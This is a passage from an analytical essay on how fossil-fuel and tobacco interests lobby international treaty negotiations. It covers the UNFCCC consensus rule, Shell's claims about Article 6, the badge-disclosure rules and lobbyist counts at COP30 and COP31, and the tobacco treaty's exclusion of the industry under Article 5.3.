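Handwriting can show that a lobbyist's words became a government's proposal, which is better evidence of authorship than anything researchers found at Codex. It does not show that other governments accepted those words, and in one well-documented dispute over wording they did not.

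In November 1995, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, met in Madrid. Scientists wanted its report to conclude that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". According to *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts, 2023), Saudi Arabia tried to block the sentence with the support of US lobbyists. Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the chapter behind the sentence, arranged a meeting that lasted all night, which the Saudis skipped. Delegations that had shared Saudi Arabia's doubts changed their minds. The Saudis gave in when faced with a footnote showing that they were now alone.

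The Global Climate Coalition then joined a public campaign accusing Santer of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. In a memo that December, the coalition's own scientists had told it that the main arguments against human-caused warming were false. The IPCC's chair answered the charges, and the parties endorsed the report in 1996. An IPCC official told Brulle in an interview that the coalition's effort was "totally ineffective". BP left the coalition in October 1996.

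### The ban from the negotiating floor

By the final negotiations before Berlin, the lobbyists had become so brazen that the chair, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada Oyuela, barred everyone without a government badge from the plenary floor. He later explained his reasons to Depledge. The ban stayed in place until mobile phones made it irrelevant.

It stopped lobbyists from prompting delegates in their seats, but they could still reach them nearby. In Berlin, Der Spiegel reported that Pearlman waited at the entrance to the plenary room for delegates to pass. At Kyoto two years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Global Warming Summit* (1997) described him crouching beside a group of officials in a smoking area and whispering strategy behind a cupped hand. *BINGOs and the global lobbyist*, an article by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, described business representatives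 at later talks in Bangkok chatting at coffee bars before a closed meeting dominated by energy companies.

The ban is not known to have changed any provision. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait maintained their main procedural objection, which was to the voting rule, throughout the Berlin conference. The ban also kept environmental groups and scientists who attended as observers off the floor, while a company employee on a national delegation could stay. It probably made influence harder to study too, because text messages usually have no witnesses, unlike notes passed across a plenary hall.

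### The voting rule that governments never adopted

The objection to voting arose over the rules of procedure, which the Berlin conference was supposed to adopt as a routine matter. The secretariat had modelled its draft on the rules of earlier environmental treaties. Under draft rule 42, the parties had to seek consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority as a last resort. Negotiators had worked under the same provision while writing the convention in 1991 and 1992 and had never used it.

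Shortly before Berlin, members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, began to argue that all substantive decisions should require consensus. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait led, with support from Nigeria, Iran and others. Their position was strong because the convention required the parties to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so a government that opposed voting could not be outvoted on the question.

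Small island states and Germany had already proposed protocols with binding targets for rich countries. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait fairly clearly wanted to keep their ability to block any strong agreement, as the lawyers Sebastian Oberthür and Hermann Ott, whom Depledge quotes, wrote. The parties left Berlin without a deal. They decided to apply all the draft rules except rule 42, as a UNFCCC document records, and they still do so today. They make decisions by consensus because they have not agreed on any other rule.

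Depledge reports that the Global Climate Coalition and the Climate Council were advising the oil exporters on exactly this point, and that the episode was a deliberate strategy to weaken the treaty. Industry therefore had access, a motive and a result it liked, but it is much less certain that the result depended on industry.

Saudi Arabia hardly needed lobbyists to persuade it to protect its oil and gas interests. According to Depledge and her colleagues, oil and gas account for half of its GDP and 70 percent of its export income, and its energy ministry, which is close to the state oil company Saudi Aramco, has always dominated the delegation. The usual tests of influence depend on a distinction between industry and government, which nearly disappears when the state owns the company.

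The Saudis may also have got the idea of insisting on consensus from an opponent, Farhana Yamin, who was advising island nations. She told Chemnick that she had mentioned in a briefing that the islands' proposal would be easier to pass if consensus were not required. Saudi delegates in the room took note, she said, and later insisted on consensus. "They would have worked it out eventually," she added. The lobbyists may therefore not have supplied the idea, though the Saudis could still have heard about the rule from Yamin and then asked Pearlman what to do about it.

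Other governments also contributed to the deadlock for their own reasons. The United States and France insisted on consensus for financial decisions because developing countries would otherwise have outvoted donors. The United States and some EU countries blocked a compromise that would have required majorities of both donors and recipients for these decisions. OPEC then proposed a three-quarters majority for all decisions, including finance, which appealed to developing countries but which donors would not accept. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN meetings, reported at the time that some EU members were still holding out over finance while OPEC states held up the rules as a whole. Even without OPEC, rule 42 might have stayed in draft for some years.

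Later events also suggest that the lobbyists did not play a decisive role. The Global Climate Coalition disbanded in 2002 and Pearlman died in 2005, yet one researcher counted 45 acts of Saudi obstruction in open meetings between 2012 and 2018. Depledge and her colleagues describe cooperation between Saudi Arabia and industry lobbyists as well documented only up to the early 2000s. Saudi Arabia probably had its own reasons for obstruction from the start, since it kept up the same tactics for a decade after Pearlman's death. However, the Saudis may have already learned everything they needed from Pearlman, whom Chemnick credits with much of their strategy.

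The lobbyists most likely helped oil exporters block a voting rule that the exporters already opposed, and made them more skilful at it. This help counts as influence, but it does not show that the climate talks would have a voting rule today if industry had not taken part.

The lack of a voting rule has mattered, though less than critics sometimes suggest. No text defines consensus, and chairs have interpreted it differently. In 2009 six countries blocked formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord. A year later in Cancún the Mexican chair overruled Bolivia, declaring that consensus did not mean unanimity, and in 2012 the chair in Doha ignored Russia's request to speak. Even at the Berlin conference, where OPEC kept out the voting rule, the parties adopted the Berlin Mandate over the objections of a few countries. A company with one friendly government therefore has a good chance of blocking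 a text but no guarantee, and its chances are better if that government is Saudi Arabia rather than Bolivia.

Depledge argues that consensus has caused governments to water down or postpone countless decisions. In *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules*, she proposes a majority of seven-eighths, or separate majorities of developed and developing countries, and believes such a rule would almost certainly have produced stronger language at the last four COPs. But it is not clear that a voting rule would have saved the plan to move away from fossil fuels at COP30, in Brazil in 2025. The Brazilian presidency told negotiators that 80 countries supported including the plan and 80 opposed it, according to Carbon Brief's *Leak casts doubt on COP30’s informal list of fossil fuel roadmap opponents*. If all 198 parties voted, 67 opponents could defeat a two-thirds majority and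 25 could defeat seven-eighths. However, the list was unreliable, since it had 14 countries on both sides, and some opponents might have given way without a veto.

Most governments do not seem eager to replace consensus with majority voting. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed getting around the deadlock by amending the convention itself, which takes only a three-quarters majority. They never gathered enough support, and governments have not formally discussed the proposal since 2018. Petri and Karlas (2025), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny*, think a move to majority voting is unlikely to win the consensus it would need.

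### Carbon trading in the Paris Agreement

Shell wanted the climate talks to produce an agreement. It belongs to the International Emissions Trading Association (IETA), a business group that promotes carbon markets and has observer status at the talks. In *International Emissions Trading Association (IETA)*, Shell describes the group as a worldwide advocacy platform. IETA wanted the 2015 Paris Agreement to provide for carbon trading, and Article 6 does so.

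In December 2018, at an IETA event during COP24 in Katowice, Poland, Shell's chief climate change adviser, David Hone, said Shell could "take some credit for the fact that Article 6 is even there at all", The Intercept reported. He said Shell had spent four years working through IETA on the need for carbon trading in the Paris Agreement. IETA had written a "straw proposal", a draft to start discussion, and Hone said many of its elements appeared in the agreement. He said parts of a second straw proposal, on the detailed rules for implementing Article 6, had also appeared in the text.

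Dirk Forrister, president of the International Emissions Trading Association (IETA), told DeSmog UK, a news site on climate lobbying, that most of the ideas IETA considered important for the market's credibility were in the negotiating text. Resilience republished the DeSmog UK report.

The Paris Agreement supports the claim more in substance than in wording. Hone's stated goal was trading in "carbon units". Article 6 instead refers to cooperation between countries, and Shell's *Without Article 6 there may be no 1.5C or even 2C* (2023) acknowledges that the article formally promotes "cooperative approaches", although negotiators treat it as a carbon-trading mechanism. According to Chemnick, the agreement uses the word "carbon" only once, about forests, which Chemnick sees as a sign of Saudi influence. Most of Article 6 concerns trading between countries, as IETA wanted, but one part covers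 non-market approaches, which campaigners against carbon trading preferred. The Intercept's account does not identify which elements of the straw proposal Hone meant.

Hone's second claim deserves more skepticism than his first, because the text he and Forrister pointed to in 2018 was a draft. Governments failed to finish the Article 6 rules in Katowice after the issue threatened to derail the final hours of the meeting (Argus Media, *UN summit edges towards article 6 agreement*). They completed them only in Glasgow in 2021. An observer's wording can enter a draft as one option among several and be dropped before adoption, so its presence in a negotiating text is weak evidence that it reached the final rules.

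Hone may also have had a motive for claiming influence. He was speaking at his own association's event, and a trade association has good reason to tell its members that their money is well spent. Jesse Bragg of Corporate Accountability, a campaign group, welcomed the remark as proof of what campaigners had long said. Both sides gained from treating a modest claim of "some credit" as an admission that Shell had helped write the treaty.

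Governments had been interested in carbon trading long before IETA's straw proposals. The Kyoto Protocol set up an emissions-trading programme in 1997, and the Clinton administration pushed for more trading the following year, hoping to bring in developing countries and satisfy the Senate. Hone said the EU's position was "not that different from how Shell sees this". He seems to have meant this as a sign of success, but it is equally consistent with Shell supporting what the EU already wanted. IETA could still have made a difference by giving negotiators a workable design when they were short of time, since Article 6 was apparently the last part of the agreement they completed in December 2015.

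Shell's stakes were commercial. Hone told The Intercept that ideally no other climate policies would overlap with a trading system, though he admitted that this was a bit idealistic. *Spillover* (2026), a report by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, finds that Shell and TotalEnergies often use carbon credits to claim that they have compensated for emissions and to present themselves as climate leaders. A company that uses credits this way has reason to care about which credits count as valid, as well as whether trading exists.

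Governments could therefore plausibly have taken the general idea from IETA, but neither Hone's remarks nor Forrister's can show that IETA's influence was decisive. The most useful evidence would be dated drafts and government submissions showing that a feature first appeared in IETA's paper, that a government then adopted it, and that it remained in the final agreement.

Members of the Supervisory Body, which oversees one of the carbon-crediting systems under Article 6, must now declare conflicts of interest and withdraw from decisions in which they have a stake, according to *Who controls COP30?* (2025), an article from the anti-corruption research centre U4. The rule does not cover the observers and delegates who argue over the Article 6 texts at the COPs. The article also cites research finding that ethics rules of this kind often do not specify how to check declarations or punish false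 ones.

### What 39 participants told Transparency International

Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, tried to examine the whole process in *Fuelling Delay*, published in October 2025. Its researchers interviewed 39 negotiators, observers and academics, watched the talks at COP29 in Baku and at the 2025 mid-year session in Bonn, and reviewed documents and earlier studies.

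Transparency International's *Fossil fuel interests are undermining UN climate negotiations* concludes that fossil-fuel interests exert influence at every stage. According to the study, industry dominates domestic political debate and often crowds out independent experts before a government settles its position. At the COPs, delegates with industry links shape wording and strategy inside the negotiating rooms, while companies sponsor events outside them. The study also concludes that these interests shaped the founding rules that let individual countries block progress.

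Interviews are a good way to learn about these channels, particularly the national one, which leaves little trace in UN documents. They are weaker evidence of what the lobbying achieved, as the conflicting accounts of the Codex labelling talks showed. Transparency International also campaigns for the reforms that its findings support.

The paper's claim about the founding rules goes further than the historical evidence supports if "fossil fuel interests" means companies. The phrase could cover both coal companies and governments that depend on oil, and the distinction between them is the main point in dispute over rule 42. The claim about negotiating rooms raises a separate problem, which the ban from the floor did not address because delegates with industry links have government badges.

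Transparency International wants delegates with conflicts of interest to withdraw from negotiations. It also recommends public registers of meetings between negotiators and the fossil-fuel industry. A register would show researchers when a lobbyist met a delegation, though not what anyone said, and they could then check whether the delegation changed its position after the meeting.

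## Disclosure rules and badges at the UN climate conferences

The UN climate secretariat publishes the names of people who register for a COP, and since 2023 it has also asked them whom they work for. A register of lobbyists' meetings is still only a proposal in the climate talks. Disclosure is a mild safeguard because it keeps nobody out. It can work only by showing the public which government or association brought an oil executive and making that choice embarrassing.

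### Who answers for each badge

A government or an admitted organisation has to nominate each participant, and the type of badge depends on who makes the nomination. In each government, an official called the national focal point enters the names and picks the badge type, according to UNFCCC's *Parties and Observer States User Manual* (2023). A *party badge* puts its holder on the national delegation, which negotiates. The same official can give an *overflow badge* to someone outside the negotiating team, such as an academic, a campaigner or a company director.

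Observer organisations, including trade associations, nominate their own people, and the host government has a separate list of guests. UNFCCC's *Provisional list of registered participants* (2025) gives the numbers for COP30 in Belém, Brazil.

| Badge | Who chooses the holder | Registered for COP30 | Asked about funding since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | National government | 11,519 | No |
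| Party overflow | National government | 11,990 | No |
| Non-governmental organisation | The organisation | 11,300 | Yes, but may decline |
| Host country guest | Host government | 1,077 | No |

Companies have good reason to prefer a government's badge. According to the UNFCCC secretariat's note *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026), each of the nine NGO groupings gets one seat in negotiation meetings, and all of business and industry shares one seat because it forms a single grouping.

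Accounts differ on how much extra access an overflow badge gives. Sabido (2026), writing for the campaign Fossil Free Politics in *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure*, says these badges give access to private negotiating spaces and government-only areas. But New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT) states in its *COP31 New Zealand Party Overflow Badge Application* that holders appear under the country's name in the participant system but do not belong to its official delegation and cannot enter closed sessions. Access may vary between governments. Campaigners often describe overflow guests as members of a delegation, which makes them sound closer to the negotiations than some are.

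### What the secretariat asks

The first disclosure rule took effect for COP28, in Dubai in 2023, and early reports made it sound compulsory. CTV News' *UN requires delegates at climate talks to reveal affiliation* reported that delegates would have to name their affiliation but could choose whether to describe their relationship with their nominator. A campaigner said in Inside Climate News' *UN Adds New Disclosure Requirements For Upcoming COP28* that disclosure "will be mandatory and will be listed publicly".

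The secretariat's September 2023 manual for governments is less strict. In a footnote, the secretariat "encourages" participants to give their home organisation, job title, department and relationship to the nominator, and warns that it will publish any refusal. A delegate could therefore decline to answer and still attend. Transparency International's *Lack of transparency over lobbying at UN climate talks undermines public trust* reports that 6,209 people at COP29 in Baku, about 15 percent of those attending, chose not to disclose their affiliation.

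For COP30, the secretariat began asking participants to disclose who is paying for their participation and to declare that it is in line with the aims of the climate treaties. UNFCCC's *Changes to the registration system and process* lists both as "optional". Participants must also pick their type of home organisation from a menu, though they can opt out of that too. The public list shows their answers and their refusals. The Independent's *Cop30 climate talks in Brazil see record presence of fossil fuel lobbyists* overstated the new rules by describing them as compelling non-government participants to state their funding.

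The new questions apply only to observers and to a small category called global climate action, which had 241 people in Belém. People with party or overflow badges still get only the 2023 questions.

The secretariat asks for the "immediate" source of funding, so an attendee whose plane ticket was bought by a trade association can answer truthfully and in full by naming the association, even if an oil company pays dues to it. Attendees also don't have to list their shareholdings, consultancies or clients, which a proper declaration of interest would require.

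Observer groups sought stricter disclosure rules in June 2026, at the mid-year session in Bonn, after the talks' first open dialogue on integrity and conflicts of interest. In Demand Climate Justice's *SB64 Intervention* (2026), two networks of environmental groups asked governments to extend the observers' disclosure requirements to party and overflow badges and to make them mandatory. The draft conclusions, UNFCCC's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026), contain neither change. They include requests that governments verify their registrations, nominate only "legally qualified" representatives, and consider how their overflow badges add to crowding and hotel prices. A year earlier, a draft at the UNFCCC talks had invited large delegations to stop at 500 overflow badges, also to save space, but governments later agreed only to the vaguer request about crowding and hotel prices.

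UNFCCC's *Notification to Parties and observer States* (2026), the invitation to COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, referred governments to both requests and committed the secretariat to publishing the affiliations that participants gave. It added no question about who pays for a government's guests. The secretariat told The Independent that national governments have "sole authority to decide who is in their delegations". The secretariat can tighten the rules for observers, and plans stricter admission criteria for their organisations, but governments would have to impose disclosure on themselves. Transparency International points out that the process also has no formal conflict-of-interest policy.

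### Counting lobbyists at COP30

The best-known counts come from Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of more than 450 organisations that wants to exclude fossil-fuel companies from the talks. In a press release reproduced in allAfrica's *Fossil Fuel Lobbyists Flood COP30 Climate Talks in Brazil* (2025), the coalition said it found 1,602 fossil-fuel lobbyists on the provisional list of participants for COP30. About 599 had overflow badges, and 164 had what the coalition calls government badges, apparently meaning party badges.

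The coalition's researchers classified the list line by line, partly with a script that identified lobbyists from earlier years, and fact-checkers then reviewed the results. The researchers used only the information in the list. They counted people as lobbyists if they could "reasonably" assume that the organisations those people represented wanted to influence policy in the fossil-fuel industry's interests. They also counted delegates from banks that had lent heavily to the industry since 2015.

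This method misses some people and includes others who are hardly oil lobbyists. It would not count an oil executive who left the affiliation field blank. According to e-mc2.gr's *Fossil fuel lobbyists outnumber all Cop30 delegations except Brazil, report says*, the total includes 148 people from the International Chamber of Commerce, which replied that only three came from fossil-fuel firms. Another 60 came from Abeeólica, Brazil's wind-power association. Some of its members may also produce oil, but most readers of the headline figure would not expect it to include a wind-power group.

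The coalition's figure of "one in every 25" participants excludes technical staff, security guards and volunteers, which is reasonable because none of them negotiates. Without them, the provisional list has 42,170 people, so the coalition's 1,602 lobbyists are about one in 26. Some people who registered did not attend. The final version, UNFCCC's *List of participants* (2025), has about 31,800 people on the same basis, a quarter fewer, and the coalition did not report how many of the 1,602 lobbyists were among them.

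The counts have also changed for reasons that have little to do with lobbying. The Journal reported more than 600 fossil fuel lobbyists at COP27 in Egypt, the last conference before the affiliation rule. The Irish Examiner's *Fossil fuel lobbyists outnumber all Cop30 delegations except Brazil, report says* gives 2,456 for COP28, 1,773 for COP29 and just over 1,600 for COP30. Although the number fell between COP29 and COP30, lobbyists' share of attendance rose by 12 percent because total attendance fell faster.

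The jump at COP28 is harder to interpret. The number of lobbyists on the list roughly quadrupled, while the secretariat's figures show that the number of people from governments and observer organisations rose by only about three-quarters. Companies may have sent many more people to Dubai. But the new rule also revealed affiliations that delegates had not previously given, and Eco-Business' *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30?* notes that recent lists name every registered participant except support staff, whereas earlier ones left out thousands of overflow guests. An unknown part of the increase therefore consists of people who were already attending, and identifying them was probably the rule's main achievement.

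All of these numbers measure attendance. A bank's sustainability officer who spent two days at panel discussions counts the same as an oil company's lawyer who spent two weeks suggesting amendments, and the list does not record what either of them did.

### A different count at COP31

For COP31, in November 2026, the coalition changed what it counted. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) identifies 103 companies and associations with poor scores from InfluenceMap, a think tank that rates how organisations lobby on climate policy. Together they had 501 people at the talks, with 222 on overflow badges, 203 with non-governmental organisations, 45 as guests of Türkiye and 31 on negotiating delegations.

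The Belém and Antalya counts cover different groups, so the two-thirds drop between them does not show that the number of lobbyists fell by that much. The earlier count included anyone with a visible link to fossil fuels, whatever their employer's record. The new one includes only groups that InfluenceMap has rated badly. It would omit an oil company that the think tank has not rated, but it adds food producers and technology companies, including Amazon, which had 12 people there. Only a few figures can be compared across the two counts. One is for the International Emissions Trading Association, the carbon-market lobby to which Shell belongs, which had 60 representatives in Belém and 29 in Antalya.

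The new method has one advantage, which is that a record of opposing climate policy is a better guide to what a delegate is likely to want than an employer's line of business. But the coalition said it had revealed the companies' "influence" as well as their presence, and a list of names combined with a lobbying score cannot show influence. The comparison that led many reports is no better evidence of it. Anderson (2026), in *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations*, repeats the finding that these groups outnumbered the delegation of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines by 100 to 1, which compares 103 separate organisations with one very small country.

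The number of people linked to the French oil company TotalEnergies depends heavily on the counting method. Kick Big Polluters Out counts five people in the company's delegation. Marchand (2026), in *Une centaine de personnes liées à TotalEnergies accréditées à la COP31*, found at least 112 people with links to the company, mostly because they came with lobby groups it belongs to. The larger figure takes into account the associations' work on the company's behalf, but an association with hundreds of members also works for its other members.

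### The people who did not answer

Transparency International's *Transparency concerns at COP30* reports that 54 percent of people on national delegations either withheld the type of their affiliation or chose a vague category such as "Guest" or "Other". Russia, Tanzania, South Africa and Mexico were among the countries that gave no affiliation for any delegate with a party badge.

At COP31, the organisation found that 19 percent of national delegates had declined to disclose their relationship with the government that nominated them (Gulati, 2026, *COP31*). The figure rises to 42 percent if it includes delegates who called themselves the government's guests. The 42 percent is not directly comparable with the previous year's 54 percent, because the earlier figure also included the category "Other" and the two may come from different questions on the form.

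A "guest" can still name an employer in another field of the form, and the campaigners identified many lobbyists this way, so the label doesn't always mean that someone is hiding something. People who left every field blank are a bigger problem, because nobody can tell a company's adviser from a junior civil servant who skipped the form. Any count of lobbyists on government badges is therefore likely to miss some.

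Australia, which led the negotiations at COP31 under an arrangement with Türkiye, had 218 business participants, 43 of them with links to fossil fuels. EU countries registered 780 business delegates, 98 percent of them on overflow badges. Outsiders worked this out within a few days of the conference opening, using the fields that delegates did fill in. They could hardly have done so without the disclosure rules.

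### Why governments admit these companies

Brazil's presidency defended the guest list at COP30 by telling The Independent that "the ecological transition requires everyone's involvement". The argument has some merit, because energy companies own much of the equipment that a climate agreement is supposed to replace. Officials who want a realistic rule on methane leaks, for example, need to know what a gas producer can measure. Some businesses also come to sell or finance cleaner technology. Gulati reports that more than 600 chief executives and senior managers attended a business forum on electrification, resilient cities and green industry alongside COP31.

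A COP is now partly a trade fair, and some executives have little interest in the treaty text. Sabido (2026), in *EU governments at COP31*, complains that lobbyists whom European governments brought to Baku used the occasion to sign gas deals. Such deals may embarrass a climate conference, but signing them is different from weakening an agreement.

The exclusion that campaigners want would also be difficult to define. If it were as broad as the COP30 count, it would shut out a wind-power association and most large banks. It would also do little about governments that are in the oil business themselves. Norway's 17 fossil-fuel representatives in Belém included six senior executives of Equinor, the national oil company, but Norwegian ministers would presumably know Equinor's views even if none of the six had attended.

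A company can give officials its views without a government's badge, either by joining an association that has observer status or by writing to them. The Supervisory Body for carbon credits issued 30 public calls for input in 2024 and 2025 and received 495 submissions. A written submission gives officials the company's data and leaves a record that its critics can read, whereas a conversation in a delegation's office usually leaves no record. The arguments for admitting companies are therefore good reasons to hear from them, but weaker reasons to seat them among the negotiators.

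### Did publicity change who came?

If disclosure works by embarrassing governments, those that campaigners have named should bring fewer lobbyists. The closest thing to a test is in the European Union. Fossil Free Politics used the participant lists to identify the governments that had brought the most lobbyists, and before COP31 it wrote to ministers in France, Italy and Belgium, and to the European Commission, asking them to bring none.

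By Sabido's count, EU governments and the Commission brought 132 fossil-fuel lobbyists to COP28, 116 to COP29 and 84 to COP30. Sabido credits this 36 percent fall partly to campaigning. But the worldwide count fell by 35 percent over the same period, including in countries where the Fossil Free Politics campaign does not operate. The European fall could therefore have the same causes as the fall elsewhere, such as smaller conferences after Dubai or the cost of getting to Belém.

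In the first week of COP31 the campaign announced that the EU had brought fewer lobbyists "following public pressure", but it published no total for the EU. France brought 17, down from 22 at COP30 in Belém. Belgium brought five, down from the eight reported in Friends of the Earth Europe's *EU Commission keeps oil and gas lobbyists away from COP30*, and no longer included the gas companies Fluxys and ENGIE. Italy brought 50, up from 12. Together, the three governments that received letters brought 72 lobbyists, up from 42 the year before. The EU's total could still have fallen from 84, but only if the other member states, which brought 42 to Belém, together brought fewer than 12 to COP31, and the campaign has not shown that they did.

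Italy's increase may be partly due to Antalya being much closer to Rome than Belém is. But it shows that a government can quadruple its number of guests even after reading a public letter and knowing that campaigners will count them within days.

The funding questions introduced in 2025, including an optional one about who had paid, do not seem to have deterred companies from using observer badges either. According to Transparency International, nearly 70 percent of the lobbyists at COP29 came on party or overflow badges, which leaves roughly 550 who came by other routes. That number rose to about 840 at COP30, when observers first faced the new questions. Four Brazilian business groups brought 206 people that year, so holding the conference in Brazil probably explains much of the rise.

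Transparency International found 339 lobbyists registered as negotiators at COP29, and Kick Big Polluters Out found 164 on government badges at COP30. According to the secretariat's final figures, the total number of party badges also fell by nearly half between the two conferences, so most of the drop in lobbyists would have occurred if governments had cut lobbyists and officials in equal proportion.

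The Commission is the most likely to have really changed its behaviour. It gave five places to fossil-fuel representatives at COP28 and none at the next three conferences. It may have responded to the campaign, if only to avoid criticism over five guests. But it has refused to make excluding fossil-fuel representatives its official policy, and no UN rule would stop it from inviting them again.

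## The tobacco treaty's exclusion of the industry

Parties to the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) refuse observer status to organisations that take tobacco money, and they have agreed that governments should keep tobacco-company employees off their delegations. The treaty took effect in 2005 and has 183 parties, which meet about every two years. These meetings are called COPs, as the climate treaty's are, but COP11 here means the tobacco meeting of November 2025.

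### The rule and the conduct behind it

In 1998 the four largest American tobacco companies settled with 46 US states for more than $200 billion, and the case made internal company documents public. According to Reuters' *Inside Philip Morris' campaign to subvert the global anti-smoking treaty* (2017), the documents showed that executives had lied for years about what they knew of smoking's dangers. In a 1989 document, Philip Morris considered "countermeasures designed to contain/neutralize/re-orient the WHO". In 2001 the WHO's member states, drawing on an expert committee's study of such documents, passed a resolution accusing the industry of having long acted with the "express intention" of undermining governments and the WHO.

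Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty, which governments adopted in 2003, requires them to protect their tobacco-control policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests" when setting and carrying out those policies, "in accordance with national law". The article is a single sentence that binds every party but does not specify what a government must do.

The parties unanimously adopted detailed guidelines in 2008, according to *Norms, rules and policy tools*, a study of Article 5.3. The WHO FCTC's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* start from the principle that the industry's interests and those of public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". Governments should therefore deal with tobacco companies only as far as is strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public where possible, for example at hearings. They should refuse partnerships with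 the industry and any legislation it offers to draft. Their delegations to the treaty's conferences should not include anyone who works for the industry or to further its interests.

The guidelines apply equally to state-owned and private tobacco companies, so a government that brought managers from its own cigarette company to a COP would plainly be going against them. The climate talks have no such rule for state oil companies.

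Nearly all of this is advice. The guidelines "encourage" governments to follow them as far as national law allows, and the treaty has no means of enforcement. Campaigners often describe the rule as stricter than it is. Corporate Accountability's *Parties should submit Declaration-of-Interest forms to protect against industry interference* (2025) tells delegates that Article 5.3, its guidelines and a related protocol "prohibit" the industry from having any role in policymaking. A spokesperson for British American Tobacco (BAT) told The Examination, a news outlet that investigates health issues, that the treaty neither excludes the industry from developing regulations nor bans contact with governments. Based on the text alone, the company's description is more accurate. But regardless of the guidelines' status, a government that let a company write its tobacco law would have trouble reconciling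 that with the binding sentence.

The parties have firmer control over who attends their conferences, because they write the rules of procedure themselves.

### Who gets into the room

Under the tobacco treaty, unlike under Codex, an organisation cannot become an observer if it takes tobacco money or has any other vested interest in the industry. Since 2018 the parties have used a list of grounds for refusal, which they adopted in response to a growing number of applications from the industry and its front groups, according to WHO's *Strengthening synergies between the World Health Assembly and the Conference*. A non-governmental organisation (NGO) must also work in more than one country and have aims that conform to the treaty's "spirit, purpose and principles". The Bureau, a small committee of officers drawn from the parties, examines each application, and the parties decide.

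Excluding the industry leaves a short list of observers. The WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Review of accreditation of nongovernmental organizations with the status of observer* (2025) lists 29 NGOs, mostly medical associations, cancer charities and tobacco-control campaigns. None declared a conflict of interest. At Codex, by contrast, industry groups often outnumber all the other observers.

The parties applied the test strictly to INTERPOL, the international police organisation. In 2011 INTERPOL accepted €15 million over three years from Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells Marlboro outside the United States. Tobacco Tactics' *INTERPOL*, a page on a website run by a University of Bath research group, puts the total at a quarter of INTERPOL's annual budget, which works out to about 8 percent a year. INTERPOL agreed to promote access to Codentify, a system PMI had developed for marking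 cigarette packs. At the time, governments were negotiating a protocol on cigarette smuggling that would require a tracking system.

INTERPOL applied to be an observer at the 2012 conference in Seoul. The parties deferred the decision and asked the Bureau to investigate, although Tobacco Reporter's *Interpol denied observer status at WHO anti-tobacco meeting in Seoul* (2012) reported a refusal. INTERPOL explained its safeguards in a July 2013 letter, part of which is reproduced in a conference document from the WHO FCTC Secretariat. The parties still rejected the application in Moscow in October 2014.

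Two sources with opposite interests agree on why INTERPOL was rejected. Chris Koddermann (2014), who led PMI's lobbying team in Moscow, told colleagues in an email that later leaked that the objections "primarily focused on INTERPOL's relationship with PMI" and on Article 5.3. No party spoke in INTERPOL's favour. A bulletin from Conicq (2014), the Brazilian government commission that oversees the treaty, also attributes the rejection to the €15 million agreement and the conflict of interest it created.

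The parties gave up some police expertise on smuggling to keep out INTERPOL, which had taken PMI's money. They were still open to other crime-fighting bodies. In 2025 the Bureau recommended admitting the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Applications for the status of observer to the Conference of the Parties* (2025). INTERPOL and PMI did not renew their deal when it ended in 2015, though nothing published links that decision to the vote in Moscow.

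The parties also excluded members of the public, for a similar reason. They closed the final session in Seoul to the public, and in Moscow Australia proposed admitting people who signed a statement that they had no tobacco links. Other delegations replied that nobody could check such statements, and the parties cleared the whole public gallery. The head of the treaty's secretariat, Vera Luiza da Costa e Silva, told Reuters that tobacco executives had been using public badges to enter the building and had then started borrowing badges from delegates they knew. Reporters could stay at first, but according to Koddermann the parties had excluded them too by the end of the week. Corporate Accountability says that tobacco representatives registered as journalists at the 2018 conference.

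PMI responded by working from outside. It had a 33-person team in Moscow and planned a "Coordinating Room" with 42 seats. In New Delhi two years later, its staff stayed at a hotel about an hour from the conference, and a Reuters journalist saw a senior Vietnamese delegate get into a van carrying a PMI executive. The company confirmed that it had met Vietnamese delegates there and said the meetings complied with Vietnamese law.

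The rule has largely kept companies out of the meetings, which makes the negotiations harder for them to follow. Koddermann described just keeping track of developments in Moscow as "an enormous task", a problem that the lobbyist Don Pearlman hardly had at the early climate talks. But companies still have contact with delegates, and the rule may even have made that contact harder to see. Andrew Cave, a PMI executive, told Reuters that delegates avoid meeting the company openly because anti-smoking groups would name and shame them. Meeting in a hotel an hour away goes against the guidelines, which recommend that contact be public.

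### Who sits on the delegations

The conference can refuse an observer, but each government chooses its own delegation, so the secretariat can do little more than write letters. In late 2015 da Costa e Silva asked Vietnam's prime minister to leave tobacco industry employees out of the country's delegation, and warned that Vietnam might otherwise be "unable to play a full part in discussions". At the 2014 conference, at least four of Vietnam's 13 delegates, including the chief delegate, came from finance-related ministries. In 2016, six of its 11 delegates, including the chief delegate, came from health agencies. The timing suggests the letter helped, but the PMI executive still met Vietnamese delegates in New Delhi.

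A company can also benefit from a delegation that includes none of its employees. In an internal presentation from 2014, PMI aimed to "move tobacco issues away" from health ministries, and Cave confirmed that it tries to persuade governments to change whom they send. Finance and trade ministries tend to care more than health ministries about tobacco revenue. Reuters reviewed the names of almost 3,500 delegates and found more than six from health for every one from finance in 2006, but just over three for every one in 2016.

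That shift suited PMI, though the company may not have caused much of it. By 2014 the parties were discussing cigarette taxes and smuggling, which finance and customs officials understand better than doctors do. Da Costa e Silva objected only to trade officials who put trade before health. The guidelines do not bar these officials, because they are genuine civil servants.

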